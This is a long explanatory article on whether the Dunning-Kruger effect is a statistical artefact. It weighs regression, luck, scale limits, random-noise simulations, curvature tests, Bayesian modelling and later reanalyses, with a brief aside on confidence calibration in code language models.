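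Ackerman, Beier and Bowen made the same point with a 2002 simulation, which *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* quotes. They generated 500 pairs of random numbers that correlated at about 0.19, as in one of the 1999 studies, and treated one number in each pair as knowledge and the other as self-reported knowledge. The bottom quarter averaged 1.22 standard deviations below the mean for knowledge but only 0.21 below for self-report. The top quarter averaged 1.36 above for knowledge and 0.27 above for self-report. Both differences were highly significant, even though the numbers were random and didn't reflect anyone's judgment of their own knowledge.

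People can misjudge their performance without producing the pattern, although *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* calls it a statistical necessity for anyone who isn't perfectly aware of their performance. Suppose two students score 30, two score 50 and two score 70, and in each pair one guesses 20 points too high and the other 20 too low. Everyone is wrong by 20 points, and scores and estimates correlate at only 0.63, but the average error at each score is zero, so the pattern doesn't appear. The formula with the square root doesn't apply here because the estimates, which run from 10 to 90, are more spread out than the scores.

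An imperfect correlation guarantees the Dunning-Kruger pattern only if the scores and estimates are equally spread, as they are when a researcher converts both to ranks. Otherwise, the pattern arises only if the estimates rise more slowly than the scores. Luck in the test score, a particular kind of imprecision in the self-estimate, or the limits of the scale could cause this.

### Luck in the score

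If 100 students each have a 50% chance of getting any question right on a 20-question test, and they all know this, each will estimate that they got ten right. By luck alone, the bottom quarter will average about seven right and the top quarter about 13. The bottom quarter will then overestimate their scores, and the top quarter underestimate theirs, by about three questions, even though every student judged their own ability perfectly.

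If the same students take a second test, the bottom quarter from the first test will get ten right on average, since bad luck doesn't carry over. Researchers can remove this source of error by sorting people by one test and comparing their estimates with their scores on another. In the formula, the covariance between the two tests replaces the variance of the scores. The covariance includes lasting differences between people but not the luck of the day.

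Joachim Krueger (not Justin Kruger) and Mueller argued in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* that the pattern can arise without any lack of self-knowledge. They pointed out that if a test is unreliable, the poorest performers are not as bad as they seem and the best are not as good. They expected regression and the better-than-average effect together to produce lopsided errors, and found that the errors stopped being lopsided when they statistically removed either one. They also found that when predicting their rank, high performers were more likely to make the mistake of neglecting their own estimates of how well others had done.

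Kruger and Dunning replied in the same journal that unreliable tests can contribute to the pattern but can't fully explain it. An exam that Ehrlinger and colleagues studied in 2008 shows why. The top quarter scored 12.6 points more than the bottom quarter, but their estimates were only 2.5 points higher, so estimates rose by about 0.2 points for each point of score. Suppose the exam had a reliability of 0.8, meaning that a fifth of the variance in scores came from luck. The 12.6-point difference in scores would then correspond to a difference of about 10 points in ability, and estimates would rise by 0.25 per point instead of 0.2. That figure would reach 1, and the pattern would disappear, only if four fifths of the variance came from luck.

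However, the reply dealt with only part of the criticism. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained* notes that regression to the mean doesn't require an unreliable test. If students are asked what percentage of the questions they got right, their actual scores contain no measurement error. Regression still occurs if their estimates are only weakly related to those scores. The same happens with height and weight, even though we can measure both almost perfectly.

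The two sides repeated this exchange twenty years later. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cites a 2017 study by Feld, Sauermann and de Grip in which economics students estimated how they had done in an exam. The researchers sorted the students by their grades in earlier courses instead of by the exam itself, and the pattern shrank somewhat but didn't disappear. In *Overconfident defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect* (2022), McIntosh and Della Sala reply that this result is expected, since sorting by another measure removes the luck but leaves the weak relationship between ability and self-estimates. The study shows that luck doesn't fully explain the pattern, but it doesn't show that low scorers have less insight.

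### Estimates that lean towards the average

A person who knows little about their own ability has good reason to guess that they are about average. Someone who has never played darts and misses with their first three throws should lower their estimate only a little, because decent players miss too. After 100 terrible throws, they should conclude that they are bad at darts. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024) give this example in *Study Report* and point out that a rational person with limited evidence will estimate their ability to be somewhere between the average and its true level.

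Suppose the average score in a class is 50, and students' impressions of their own scores are so vague that their most accurate guess is halfway between 50 and their impression. If they guess this way, students who scored 20 will guess 35 on average and students who scored 80 will guess 65, so the low scorers will overestimate by 15 points. If all the students reported their impressions unadjusted, the pattern would disappear, but their typical error would be about 40% larger. The pattern can therefore result from people making the best possible use of poor information.

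Whether the pattern appears also depends on how we sort the students. Among all the students who say 35, the average score is 35, because their estimates allow for their uncertainty. So when we sort by estimate, the students with low estimates don't look overconfident. The error appears only when we sort by score, which the students didn't know when they made their estimates.

Greenberg and Cobeta gave intelligence tasks to 1,817 people in the United States and asked how many of 100 random people of their own age and gender they would beat on an IQ test. On average, the bottom quarter placed themselves at the 63rd percentile and the top quarter at the 70th. To look for a cause, Greenberg and Cobeta simulated people on an IQ scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Adding random errors to the self-estimates made almost no difference, even when the errors had a standard deviation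 of 30. The pattern appeared when the simulated self-estimates leaned towards the average. After they added six IQ points to every self-estimate to account for the better-than-average effect, the simulated line nearly matched the real one.

They could choose how strongly the simulated people leaned towards the average, so the close match isn't independent evidence that real people do the same. They acknowledge that errors in their intelligence test must also have contributed. The simulation does show that "noise" in the noise-plus-bias account can't just mean random errors. Random errors make individual estimates worse, but they make low scorers overestimate only if people also lean towards some common value or the end of the scale limits their estimates.

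### A hard test turns the pattern around

If everyone's estimates lean towards a common value, the group whose actual performance is closest to that value will look most accurate. People tend to think they are better than average at tasks that seem easy, such as driving, and are more pessimistic about tasks that seem hard. If everyone claimed the 35th percentile on a very hard quiz, for example, the bottom quarter would overestimate by only 22.5 points on average, while the top quarter would underestimate by 52.5.

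Burson, Larrick and Klayman found a reversal of this kind. In McIntosh and Della Sala's account, the researchers made quiz questions harder by requiring very precise answers, and people generally rated themselves low. The worst performers' estimates were fairly accurate, while the best performers greatly underestimated themselves. If the size of the error measured insight, the most skilled people would be the ones with the metacognitive problem.

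McIntosh and Della Sala say that the dual-burden account cannot explain this reversal. It can't on its own, but its supporters could say that low scorers were still unaware of their errors and that a general pessimism happened to lower their estimates to the right level. Kruger and Dunning had already explained top scorers' underestimates separately, by saying that good performers think too highly of others. The experiment does show that we can't infer insight from an accurate estimate. A low scorer who says 35 because the quiz seemed hard for everyone knows no more about her answers than one who says 65 because it seemed easy.

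### The ends of the scale

A student who gets 2 out of 100 can overestimate their score by 98 points but underestimate it by only two. The reverse is true for a student who gets 98. Even if people don't lean towards the average, their errors near the ends of the scale can only be large in one direction. Krajc and Ortmann observed in 2008 that the same applies to quarters, since someone in the bottom quarter who places themselves in the wrong quarter has to choose a higher one. A second test doesn't remove this limit because the scale still ends at 0 and 100.

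Magnus and Peresetsky argue that these limits explain the whole pattern. They studied 665 second-year students at an economics college in Moscow who took a statistics exam in two parts. After the first part, the students predicted their total grade out of 100, and anyone whose prediction was within three points of their grade earned an extra point. The average prediction was 38.6 and the average grade was 39.8, so the students were not overconfident as a group.

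In Magnus and Peresetsky's model, a student's prediction is the actual grade plus random noise. If the noise pushes the prediction below 0 or above 100, the model moves it to a random distance inside the limit, because no student predicts exactly 0 or 100. The amount of noise is the same for every student, and no student's prediction is pulled towards the average. They report that the model fits the data almost perfectly and conclude that the effect is a statistical artefact that "does not reflect human nature".

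But the near-perfect fit requires far more noise than the students showed. Magnus and Peresetsky first looked for the settings that made the individual predictions most likely, and got noise with a standard deviation of 12.7 points. This is realistic, since the differences between predictions and grades had a standard deviation of 13. But with so little noise, few predictions reach the limits. Their formula gives an average prediction of about 21 for students with a grade of 20, and about 78 for those with 80. This agrees well with the data for low grades but not for high ones.

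The near-perfect fit came from choosing the settings that brought the curve as close as possible to the average predictions. These settings put the noise at 29.6 points, more than twice the spread of the students' actual errors. The average predictions become about 24 for a grade of 20 and 69 for a grade of 80. The good students in Moscow evidently predicted lower grades than the limit at 100 can explain, perhaps because they leaned towards the average. Only 14% of the grades were above 60, so this part of the curve is the least certain. The limits of the scale are a real source of the pattern, but they seem to have been a minor one in this exam.

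### Random numbers and the "autocorrelation" slogan

The most popular argument against the Dunning-Kruger effect is that a computer can produce the same pattern from random numbers. Nuhfer and colleagues published such simulations in 2016. In *Quantifying Metacognition*, a short introduction to them, Nuhfer compares people's knowledge of their own ability to music on the radio, and the errors in their answers to static. Nuhfer warns that some of the standard graphs turn pure static into an orderly picture, which researchers then mistake for a real signal.

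*Everything you thought you knew about the Dunning-Kruger effect might be wrong* (Gaze, 2023) describes a simulation in which Gaze's team gave each of 1,154 imaginary people a random test score and a random self-assessment from 1 to 100. The average self-assessment was about 50 in every quarter of scorers, so the bottom quarter overestimated by 37.5 percentile points. Gaze concludes that the effect is an artefact of the research design, and that Kruger and Dunning showed only that most people think they are better than average.

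This argument rests on the premise that a real psychological effect "cannot be rigorously replicated using random noise", as Jonathan Jarry puts it in an article for McGill University. Fix (2022) summed up the argument in a title, *The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation*. Autocorrelation normally means the correlation of a series with its own earlier values, such as today's temperature with yesterday's, but Fix uses the word for correlating a variable with something calculated from it. Readers of the usual graph are led to compare *Y* − *X* with *X*, and since *X* is on both sides, random data will produce a strong correlation. Fix infers that the effect has nothing to do with human psychology.

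Fix is right about the subtraction, and also right that one of the two lines in the usual graph carries no information. When researchers sort people into quarters by percentile, the quarters' actual percentiles always average 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5, so only the line for self-estimates carries information about the people.

The conclusion doesn't follow, though. For example, a thermometer stuck at 20°C reads 15 degrees too high when the temperature is 5°C and 10 degrees too low when it is 30°C. Its error has a correlation of −1 with the temperature for any list of temperatures, including random ones, but the thermometer is still broken. A working thermometer has zero error every day, even though we calculate the error by the same subtraction.

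The first reader to comment on Fix's article made essentially this objection. Fix presents random data as data that could not contain a Dunning-Kruger effect. But people whose self-assessments are random have no idea how good they are, which would itself be surprising. To model a world without the pattern, we should simulate people who know their scores. Random numbers show that the pattern can arise without low scorers having less self-knowledge than high scorers, but not that it can arise when everyone has good self-knowledge.

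The random data produce equal errors at the top and bottom, whereas real estimates are too high on average and rise somewhat with performance. Those two differences are what real people add to the graph. A 2021 blog post about Jarry's article, *Can the “Dunning-Kruger effect” be explained as a misunderstanding of regression*, sensibly argues for asking what is going on rather than whether such effects are "real" or "not real".

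### First-year students and professors

*How Random Noise and a Graphical Convention Subverted Behavioral Scientists' Explanations* (Nuhfer, Fleisher and colleagues, 2017) also reports real data from 1,154 people. They took a 25-question test of whether they understood how science works and rated their ability to answer each question. When the researchers sorted the participants by score, the usual pattern appeared. They then sorted them by academic rank instead, which doesn't put the test score on both sides of the comparison. The 448 undergraduates in their first years of study overestimated themselves by 2.1 percentage points on average, and the 69 professors underestimated themselves by 2.4. The difference was not significant. The professors judged themselves more precisely, though, because their errors were less widely scattered.

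Fix presents this as a statistically valid test in which the Dunning-Kruger effect disappears. It is good evidence against the popular idea that beginners are full of confidence and experts full of doubt. It is weaker evidence about low scorers, because academic rank is a rough guide to performance on this test. More advanced students made up 39% of the bottom quarter, and the newer undergraduates made up 17% of the top quarter. Sorting people by rank therefore mixes high and low scorers in every group, which would shrink the pattern even if it were real.

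People also know their own academic rank. Suppose each undergraduate guesses the average undergraduate score and each professor guesses the average professor score. Both groups will be right on average, although nobody knows how well they did personally. Within each group, the lowest scorers will still overestimate themselves the most.

Nuhfer and colleagues object more generally that averages for quarters hide how much people differ. According to Gaze, only 16.5% of the students in the bottom quarter on the science test significantly overestimated themselves and 3.9% significantly underestimated themselves, so nearly 80% were fairly good at judging their ability. Dunning complains that this research sorts people into crude categories, such as those who are more or less than 20 points overconfident. On a 25-question test, 20 points is five questions, so a student could be quite wrong about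 her score without being counted as significantly overconfident. Still, a typical low scorer who is off by a few questions is much less deluded than popular accounts of the effect suggest. Asking about each question separately may also have helped students judge themselves accurately, since it gives them less room to fall back on a general opinion of themselves than asking for a percentile does.

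### Careless guessers

Some people who take a test for research don't try. People who click at random through a test with four options per question will get about 25% right, and if they also pick their self-ratings at random, those ratings will average about 50%. Nearly all of them end up in the bottom quarter of scores. If they are 5% of all participants, they make up about a fifth of that quarter, and their average overestimate of 25 points adds about five points to the quarter's average error.

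Nuhfer and Fleisher (2026), in *Unskilled but Aware of It*, argue that people who answer at random add a great deal to the Dunning-Kruger pattern, contrary to recent claims in psychology that guessing makes it smaller. They collected 11,229 scores on the science test, along with each participant's overall self-rating at the end, and simulated an equal number of people who answered at random. They conclude that at least 90% of the real participants took the test seriously and were about as likely to underestimate themselves as to overestimate, usually by modest amounts. Random guessers could account for nearly everyone who grossly overestimated their score.

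Guessing can make the pattern smaller or larger, depending on whether students guess honestly or click carelessly. A student who knows five answers out of 25 and honestly guesses the other 20, with four options each, will get about ten right. If she counts only the answers she knew, she will say five and underestimate herself. Such lucky guesses raise weak students' scores without raising their self-ratings, which makes the pattern smaller. Careless clicking makes it larger because the self-rating is as meaningless as the answers.

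Random guessers could account for the gross overestimates, but so could students with a firm but mistaken idea of science, who would also get low scores and rate themselves highly. The two numbers alone aren't enough to distinguish these students from careless ones. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation when the results matter to people, as in a study Dunning cites of more than 1,100 medical students on a course in obstetrics and gynaecology. Those who got a D+ or lower in the final exam had expected a B− on average, while those who got an A had expected a B+.

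### What regression leaves unexplained

Dunning also uses the medical students to argue that such misjudgements may have consequences whatever their cause. A student who is about to fail but expects a B− has less reason to ask for help, and it makes no difference to her patients whether statisticians would attribute her mistake to regression. The pattern describes real errors, except where luck in the score or careless answers have created it.

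McIntosh and Della Sala accept that the pattern is strong, and deny only that it is evidence for the dual-burden account.

Dunning makes a better objection in a 2011 passage quoted in *The Dunning-Kruger Effect Explained*. He writes that calling the pattern a regression effect is "merely relabeling it", because someone still has to explain why people's estimates are so weakly related to their performance. This seems right. Height and weight correlate imperfectly because people differ in build, diet and muscle. Self-estimates and scores must also correlate imperfectly for some reason, and calling the pattern regression doesn't identify that reason. The blog post answers that people's uncertainty about their performance is explanation enough. That is enough to explain why low scorers overestimate more than high scorers do, but not why a student who has just spent an hour on a test should be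 so uncertain how it went.

One possible reason is that people don't notice their errors. If everyone fails to notice half of their errors and never doubts a right answer, a 12-point difference in scores becomes a six-point difference in estimates, which is enough to produce the pattern. Part of Kruger and Dunning's explanation may therefore be true of everybody and be part of what their critics call noise.

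The critics have shown that the pattern can arise even if low scorers are as good as others at noticing their own errors. Evidence that they are worse has to come from something other than the larger average error in their self-estimates. For example, their estimates might be more widely scattered than those of high scorers, which Gignac and Zajenkowski tested in 2020.

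## Does anything remain after the statistical corrections?

If the Dunning-Kruger pattern comes only from everyone's self-estimates leaning towards the same value, a graph of those estimates against scores should show a straight line, with about the same scatter around it at every score. If low scorers also have a special lack of insight, their estimates might scatter more widely, because people who can't tell how they did could say almost anything. The line might also be flatter at the bottom than at the top. If weak students can't tell a score of 4 from a score of 8, those with either score will give much the same estimate, while strong students who got 14 will still give lower estimates than those who got 18.

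Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact*, proposed looking for these signs instead of comparing score quartiles. Researchers can check for both signs without subtracting scores from estimates, so the arithmetic link between score and estimation error doesn't interfere.

### Tests for scatter and curvature

The *Glejser test* checks whether the scatter in self-estimates changes with scores. A researcher fits a straight line that predicts self-estimates from scores, measures how far each person's estimate is from the line in either direction, and correlates these distances with the scores. The correlation is negative if low scorers' estimates are more widely scattered.

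To test for curvature, the researcher adds the squared score to the equation:

self-estimate = *a* + *b* × score + *c* × score²

If *c* is positive, estimates rise more steeply among high scorers, as we would expect under the dual-burden account. *Segmented regression* serves a similar purpose. It fits two straight lines that meet at some score, so the researcher can compare their slopes.

The scatter of people's estimates doesn't establish whether low scorers have less insight than high scorers. Low scorers who have all learned the same wrong rule and trust it will give estimates that are high and close together. A few low scorers clicking at random would widen the scatter, even if the rest had as much insight as high scorers.

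The curvature test is more relevant, but it can easily miss a real difference. The line is straight if everyone overlooks the same share of their errors and never doubts a right answer. On a 20-question test, though, weaker students might overlook a larger share of their errors.

| Right answers | Share of errors missed | Answers the student believes are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 14.0 |
| 11 | 48% | 15.3 |
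| 17 | 36% | 18.1 |

Failing to notice 60% of one's errors instead of 36% is a large difference in insight, but it bends the curve only slightly. A straight line from the top row to the bottom row passes through 16.0 in the middle, only 0.7 questions above the curve. Detecting this bend takes a very large sample because people with the same score often give estimates that differ by several questions.

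### Intelligence and creativity

Gignac and Zajenkowski applied both tests to data from 929 people in the general community, who assessed their own intelligence and took the advanced version of Raven's matrices. The scatter did not differ significantly between low and high scorers, and the relation between self-assessed and measured intelligence was essentially a straight line. They concluded that the effect may exist for some skills but is probably much smaller than earlier studies suggested.

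In *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, Hiller (2023) objected that the equal scatter probably resulted from the way Gignac and Zajenkowski recoded the self-ratings. They replied in *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) that they had repeated the analysis with the recoding Hiller recommended and still found no evidence for the effect.

A more serious limitation is that these people assessed their intelligence, not their performance on the test. Someone can judge her intelligence by her school grades, her job and what other people tell her, so it hardly matters whether she noticed her mistakes on the matrices. The study is therefore weaker evidence about whether low scorers overlook their errors than about whether less intelligent people are worse at judging their intelligence.

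By contrast, Clearer Thinking, the organisation that published Greenberg and Cobeta's study, reports that both tests supported the effect in its own data on intelligence, though it has doubts about whether this is a "real" Dunning-Kruger effect.

*No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* (Lebuda, Hofer and colleagues, 2024) compares the old and new methods on the same people. In two online studies, the researchers asked 425 and 317 participants for creative uses of everyday objects such as a brick or a car tyre, and independent raters judged how creative the answers were. Participants rated their own creativity on this task before and after doing it, both in absolute terms and compared with other people, which gave four self-ratings in each study and eight analyses in all.

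When Lebuda and colleagues split people into quarters, all eight analyses showed the Dunning-Kruger pattern. All eight Glejser correlations were negative, as the effect predicts, but they were tiny (between −0.05 and −0.13) and only four were statistically significant. The curvature test was significant only for relative ratings made before the task in the first study, and that result did not recur in the second.

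These results show that dividing people into quarters can produce a striking pattern when there is little other effect, but they are not good evidence that no other effect exists. Lebuda and colleagues note that detecting a correlation of 0.1 with reasonable confidence takes more than 780 people, so eight small correlations in the same direction may reflect a small real effect. The eight results are not independent, though, because each person contributed to four of them. The creativity scores also came from only two or three objects per person and were not very reliable, which makes any relation with self-ratings harder to detect.

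Creativity is also an odd choice for testing whether people notice their errors, because a use for a brick can't be wrong in the way that a sum can. The participants were not overconfident overall. After the task, the bottom quarter overestimated their percentile rank by about 25 points, and the top quarter underestimated theirs by about 37.

### A model of how people estimate their score

The most thorough attempt to find a curve is by Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect*. They repeated the 1999 grammar and logic studies online, using the closest versions of the original questions they could obtain. Each test had 20 questions with five options per question. After excluding people who did not understand the instructions, finished in under five minutes or seemed to have taken part twice, they had 3,515 people for grammar and 3,543 for logic.

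Jansen and colleagues needed samples this large. Pilot studies with 250 people had suggested a slight curve, and the researchers used the results to simulate bigger studies. With 4,000 people per test, 85% of the simulated grammar studies and 82% of the simulated logic studies favoured the Dunning-Kruger explanation. An earlier paper on the model, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, had found only weak support for it in two experiments.

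The model treats each person as a statistician who estimates their own ability from two things: what they believed beforehand, and which of their answers seem right. It starts from a standard formula in educational testing. If θ is a person's ability and β is the difficulty of a question, the chance of a right answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

The probability of a correct answer, *P*, is 50% when ability equals difficulty and 73% when ability is one unit higher. Because the questions were multiple-choice, Jansen and colleagues raised *P* to allow for lucky guesses.

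People can't be certain which of their answers are right, so the model includes an error rate, ε. This is the chance that a person misjudges an answer, either taking a wrong one for right or a right one for wrong. The chance that an answer seems right is then

(1 − ε) × *P* + ε × (1 − *P*)

With ε = 0, people know exactly which answers are right. With ε = 0.5, they might as well toss a coin.

Suppose ε is 0.4. Someone who got four of 20 answers right will think, on average, that 8.8 are right (0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 16), and someone who got 16 right will think that 11.2 are. Their actual scores differ by 12, but the number of answers that seem right differs by only 2.4, and chance typically shifts that number by about two. People who know their judgement is this unreliable should therefore stay close to what they believed before the test. In the model they do, because they follow Bayes' rule, which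 gives prior beliefs more weight when the evidence is weaker.

Jansen and colleagues compared two versions of this model. In the simpler one, ε is the same for everybody. In the Dunning-Kruger version, ε falls as the score rises, so low scorers are worse at judging their answers.

Both versions pull everyone's estimate towards the same prior belief about ability, so low scorers overestimate themselves. This happens even when ε is zero, because 20 questions are too few to establish someone's ability. When ε falls as the score rises, the pull is stronger for low scorers than for high scorers. Low scorers' estimates therefore barely change from one score to the next, and the line gets steeper as scores rise.

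Both versions closely fit the averages for the four quarters of participants, so those averages can't distinguish them. Jansen and colleagues therefore fitted both versions to each person's estimate.

| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 10.2 | 9.5 |
| Average estimate | 12.5 | 10.9 |
| ε if it is the same for everybody | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| ε if it depends on the score | 0.45 − 0.10 × share right | 0.50 − 0.15 × share right |
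| BIC with the same ε for everybody | 19,303 | 19,847 |
| BIC with ε depending on the score | 19,274 | 19,798 |

The *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC) measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty for each extra parameter, so lower values are better. The Dunning-Kruger version's BIC is lower by 29 for grammar and 49 for logic, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than ten as very strong evidence. The likelihood ratio tests also support this version, as does a simple quadratic regression, which fitted both sets of data better than a straight line.

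With these samples, the curve is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the fitted change in ε is small. On the grammar test, someone with five right answers would misjudge 42.5% of their answers, and someone with 15 right would misjudge 37.5%. Over 20 questions, that is 8.5 answers compared with 7.5. On the logic test, it is about 9.3 compared with 7.8. These figures are approximate because Jansen and colleagues tried values of each parameter only in steps of 0.05.

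Letting ε depend on the score reduced the squared errors of the model's predictions by only 1.0% on grammar and 1.6% on logic. The published figures also imply that even this better version accounts for only about 9% of the variation in people's grammar estimates and 5% in their logic estimates, so most of the variation comes from something other than their scores.

### What the error rate measures

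Jansen and colleagues asked people to estimate their total score after the test, then inferred the "error rate", ε, by finding the value that best explained those estimates. They did not observe people misjudging individual answers, although the name suggests they did, because participants never said which answers they thought were right. Confidence ratings after each answer would provide that information.

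This matters because strong prior beliefs could produce the same curve. In the model, people who are very sure of their prior beliefs behave much like people with a high ε, since both pay little attention to how the test went. Jansen and colleagues held the strength of prior beliefs fixed and varied ε, but they say their conclusions apply to people's general capacity to learn about their ability from their performance, not to ε in particular. Low scorers may therefore be worse at recognising wrong answers, or they may recognise them equally well but be more reluctant to change their opinion of themselves. Kruger and Dunning proposed only the first explanation.

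The model also assumes that everyone has the same prior belief on average. That is doubtful, since someone who has always struggled with grammar presumably expects a lower score than someone who edits books for a living. Jansen and colleagues asked participants to predict their scores before the test, but they based this analysis only on the estimates made afterwards. An obvious next step would be to use each person's prediction as their prior belief.

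Even if low scorers do misjudge more of their answers, this would show only that they have lower metacognitive sensitivity. We couldn't infer anything about their metacognitive efficiency from it, because ε should fall as skill rises even if everyone makes equally good use of what they know.

In *The Dunning-Kruger effect revisited*, a commentary in the same journal, Mazor and Fleming (2021) say that combining modelling with a large replication gave new insight into what drives the effect. That seems fair, since earlier studies had mostly argued over quartile averages that either explanation could produce, whereas Jansen and colleagues worked out where the explanations differ and collected enough data to test those differences.

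### How many people does the curve affect?

In *Rethinking the Dunning-Kruger effect*, Gignac (2024) reached a much more dismissive conclusion from two samples of about 3,500 people who took tests of grammar and logical reasoning. The tests and sample sizes match those of Jansen and colleagues, so the data are probably the same.

Gignac measured the effect by fitting a straight line and then a LOESS curve, a flexible curve that follows the average estimate among people with similar scores. The gap between the two at a given score is the extra overestimation that a straight line can't explain. It was never more than 7 to 9 percentile points, and it was confined to about 0.2% of the participants (about seven people in a sample of 3,500), all of whom had scored no better than chance.

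Gignac adds that the scores were unreliable at the extremes, with a reliability of only about 0.40. This alone could produce a curve. Among people who guess every answer, those with six right are no more skilled than those with two, only luckier, so there is no reason for their estimates to be higher. The line would then be flat at the bottom because the scores there carry little information, even if people knew they were guessing. Jansen and colleagues allow for guessing in their model but assume that ability has the same distribution for everybody and that people paid attention throughout.

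The two analyses are compatible if the curve is real but slight, because a large sample can make researchers nearly certain that a line bends even if it bends only a little.

But the figure of 0.2% covers only the people for whom the curve is clearly above the straight line, and more than one person in 500 may lack insight. A straight line fitted to a gentle curve will run close to it nearly everywhere, so the gap can only be large at the ends, where there are few people. In the table of missed errors above, every student with five right answers overlooks nine mistakes, but Gignac's method would attribute most of this to the straight line. The method measures how much low scorers depart from the general trend, and that trend may exist largely because people fail to notice their errors.

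Gignac also simulated a plausible Dunning-Kruger effect for cognitive ability. The simulated effect added 20 points of overestimation at an IQ of 55 and 7 points at an IQ of 70. Only 0.14% of people have an IQ of 55 or lower, and 2.3% have an IQ of 70 or lower. Gignac concludes that the effect is unlikely ever to matter for an appreciable part of the population. That conclusion is justified for the extra overestimation at the very bottom, and it rules out the popular picture of a large group of incompetent people who are uniquely deluded.

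### Removing luck from the scores

Curvature tests don't measure the linear part of the pattern, which includes most of the overestimation. Some of that overestimation is due to luck. In *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*, Feld, Sauermann and de Grip (2017) developed a way to correct for it.

If all students predicted exactly the exam grade that matches their skill, and luck accounted for a fifth of the variation in grades, overestimation would still fall by 0.2 points for every extra point of grade.

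Feld and colleagues corrected for this by using the student's grade point average as an *instrumental variable*. They used it to predict the exam grade and then related overestimation to the predicted grade instead of the actual one. Luck in the exam does not affect grades in other courses, so in the example the slope would become zero. Among the real economics students, the slope became significantly weaker but did not disappear.

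The correction may even go too far. It assumes that luck in earlier grades has no effect on students' predictions, but students know those grades and probably use them. Someone who was lucky in earlier courses may predict a higher exam grade than her skill justifies. This would make students with high averages look more overconfident than they are and hide part of the difference between them and weaker students.

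Subtracting performance from confidence can mislead even when luck plays almost no part. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports the pattern in six language models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, which answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Most languages had about 1,000 questions, so chance had little effect on the scores. The paper defines overconfidence as a model's average confidence minus its actual performance. A model that stated 90% confidence in every answer would therefore look more overconfident in the languages it knew least. It would be badly calibrated, but this wouldn't show that it was worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones in those languages. The paper's second measure is weaker still, because it ranks questions by confidence and rescales the ranking from 0 to 1, which doesn't produce a probability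 comparable to a success rate. The paper's correlations don't settle the matter either. They relate performance to the difference between two measures of confidence, apparently absolute minus relative, and they are positive, so on that measure overestimation grows with performance. The paper leaves open whether the effect is purely statistical.

### Are the most able the most overconfident?

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, argue that overconfidence evolved as a credible signal of ability because misplaced self-belief harms able people less. They also claim that a proper correction reverses the Dunning-Kruger pattern. In an article for The Conversation, *Why overconfidence so often leads to success in life*, they explain that they reanalysed a large replication with several thousand participants. They started from the idea of grouping people by expected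 rather than actual score, and extended it to treat randomness in scores and predictions equally. In this analysis, people who expected higher scores performed better and were also more overconfident.

The samples of Jansen and colleagues show how such a reversal could happen. The grammar estimates had a standard deviation of 3.9 questions, compared with 3.4 for the scores, and the logic estimates were also more spread out than the scores. If luck and random error make up the same share of both, the estimates will still be more spread out than the scores once that share is removed. People at the top will then be further above average in their estimates than in their ability, and so look more overconfident.

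The conclusion depends mostly on that assumption, which is hard to justify. To find out whether less skilled people overestimate themselves more, we need to remove luck from the scores, because it puts people in the wrong group. We don't need to remove random error from the estimates, because if some weak students guess too high at random and others too low, their average estimate stays the same.

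In these samples, the less skilled would still overestimate themselves more even with luck removed from the scores. The published fits imply that estimates rose by roughly a third of a question for each extra right answer in grammar, and by a quarter in logic. If the true rise were one question, luck would have to account for about two thirds of the variance in the grammar scores and three quarters in the logic scores. But luck can add a variance of at most 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5 to a 20-question test, and the total variance was about 11.6 in grammar and 12.9 in logic. Luck therefore accounted for at most 43% of the variance in grammar and 39% in logic.

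The University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head* claims more than this evidence supports when it calls the effect an artefact of flawed statistical analysis and says that the most capable people are the most overconfident. Dawson and de Meza's claim that luck exaggerates the overconfidence of low scorers is better supported, and Feld and colleagues had already shown this.

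### Are students an unusual group?

Another explanation concerns who takes part. Krajč and Ortmann (2008), in *Are the unskilled really that unaware?*, argued that low scorers misjudge their standing because it is harder for them to work out from the information they have, not because their judgement is biased. Their argument depends on how ability is distributed at selective universities, which admit students from the upper end of the range, where many are just above the entry standard and progressively fewer are at higher levels.

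In a group like this, a small mistake about ability can mean a large mistake about rank for someone near the bottom. Suppose ability follows an exponential curve, with the most students just above the entry standard and steadily fewer at higher levels. A student at the 12th or 13th percentile who overrates her ability by half a unit will place herself at about the 47th. A student at the 87th or 88th who makes the same mistake will place himself at about the 92nd, and if he underrates himself by half a unit, at about the 79th. Her estimate of her rank is wrong by more than 30 percentile points, and his by less than ten. She can't underrate herself by half a unit, because that would put her below the entry standard, which she knows she met.

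Schlösser, Dunning and colleagues (2013) tested this account in *How unaware are the unskilled?* and, according to Jansen and colleagues, refuted it by showing that its statistical assumptions did not fit the data from 1999. If ability were as lopsided as Krajč and Ortmann suppose, the top quarter should be much further from the average than the bottom quarter. In the published results for the logic test, the top quarter scored 4.0 questions above the average and the bottom quarter 3.3 below it, which is only slightly lopsided. On the grammar test, the bottom quarter was further from the average, at 4.1 below compared with 3.1 above for the top quarter. These scores offer the theory little support, although they are an imperfect guide to the distribution of ability because an easy test compresses the differences between the best students.

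The argument also applies much more to ranks than to raw scores. In a crowded group, a slight overestimate can put someone many places too high, but crowding doesn't explain why students in the bottom quarter thought they had answered about four more questions correctly than they had. The online participants in the study by Jansen and colleagues were not a group selected through university admissions, yet those with the lowest scores still overestimated them substantially.

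## What do ratings after each answer show about low scorers?

Jansen and colleagues used a single estimate of the total to infer how often people misjudge their answers. The psychologist Robert McIntosh and his co-authors have instead asked people after every attempt. *Wise Up* (McIntosh, Fowler and colleagues, 2019) began with two simple tasks, pointing at a dot and recalling a dot's position after a delay. A first block of trials measured each person's skill. In a second block, people said after every trial whether they had hit the target. Because the blocks were separate, luck in the first could not create a link between low skill and overestimation in the second.

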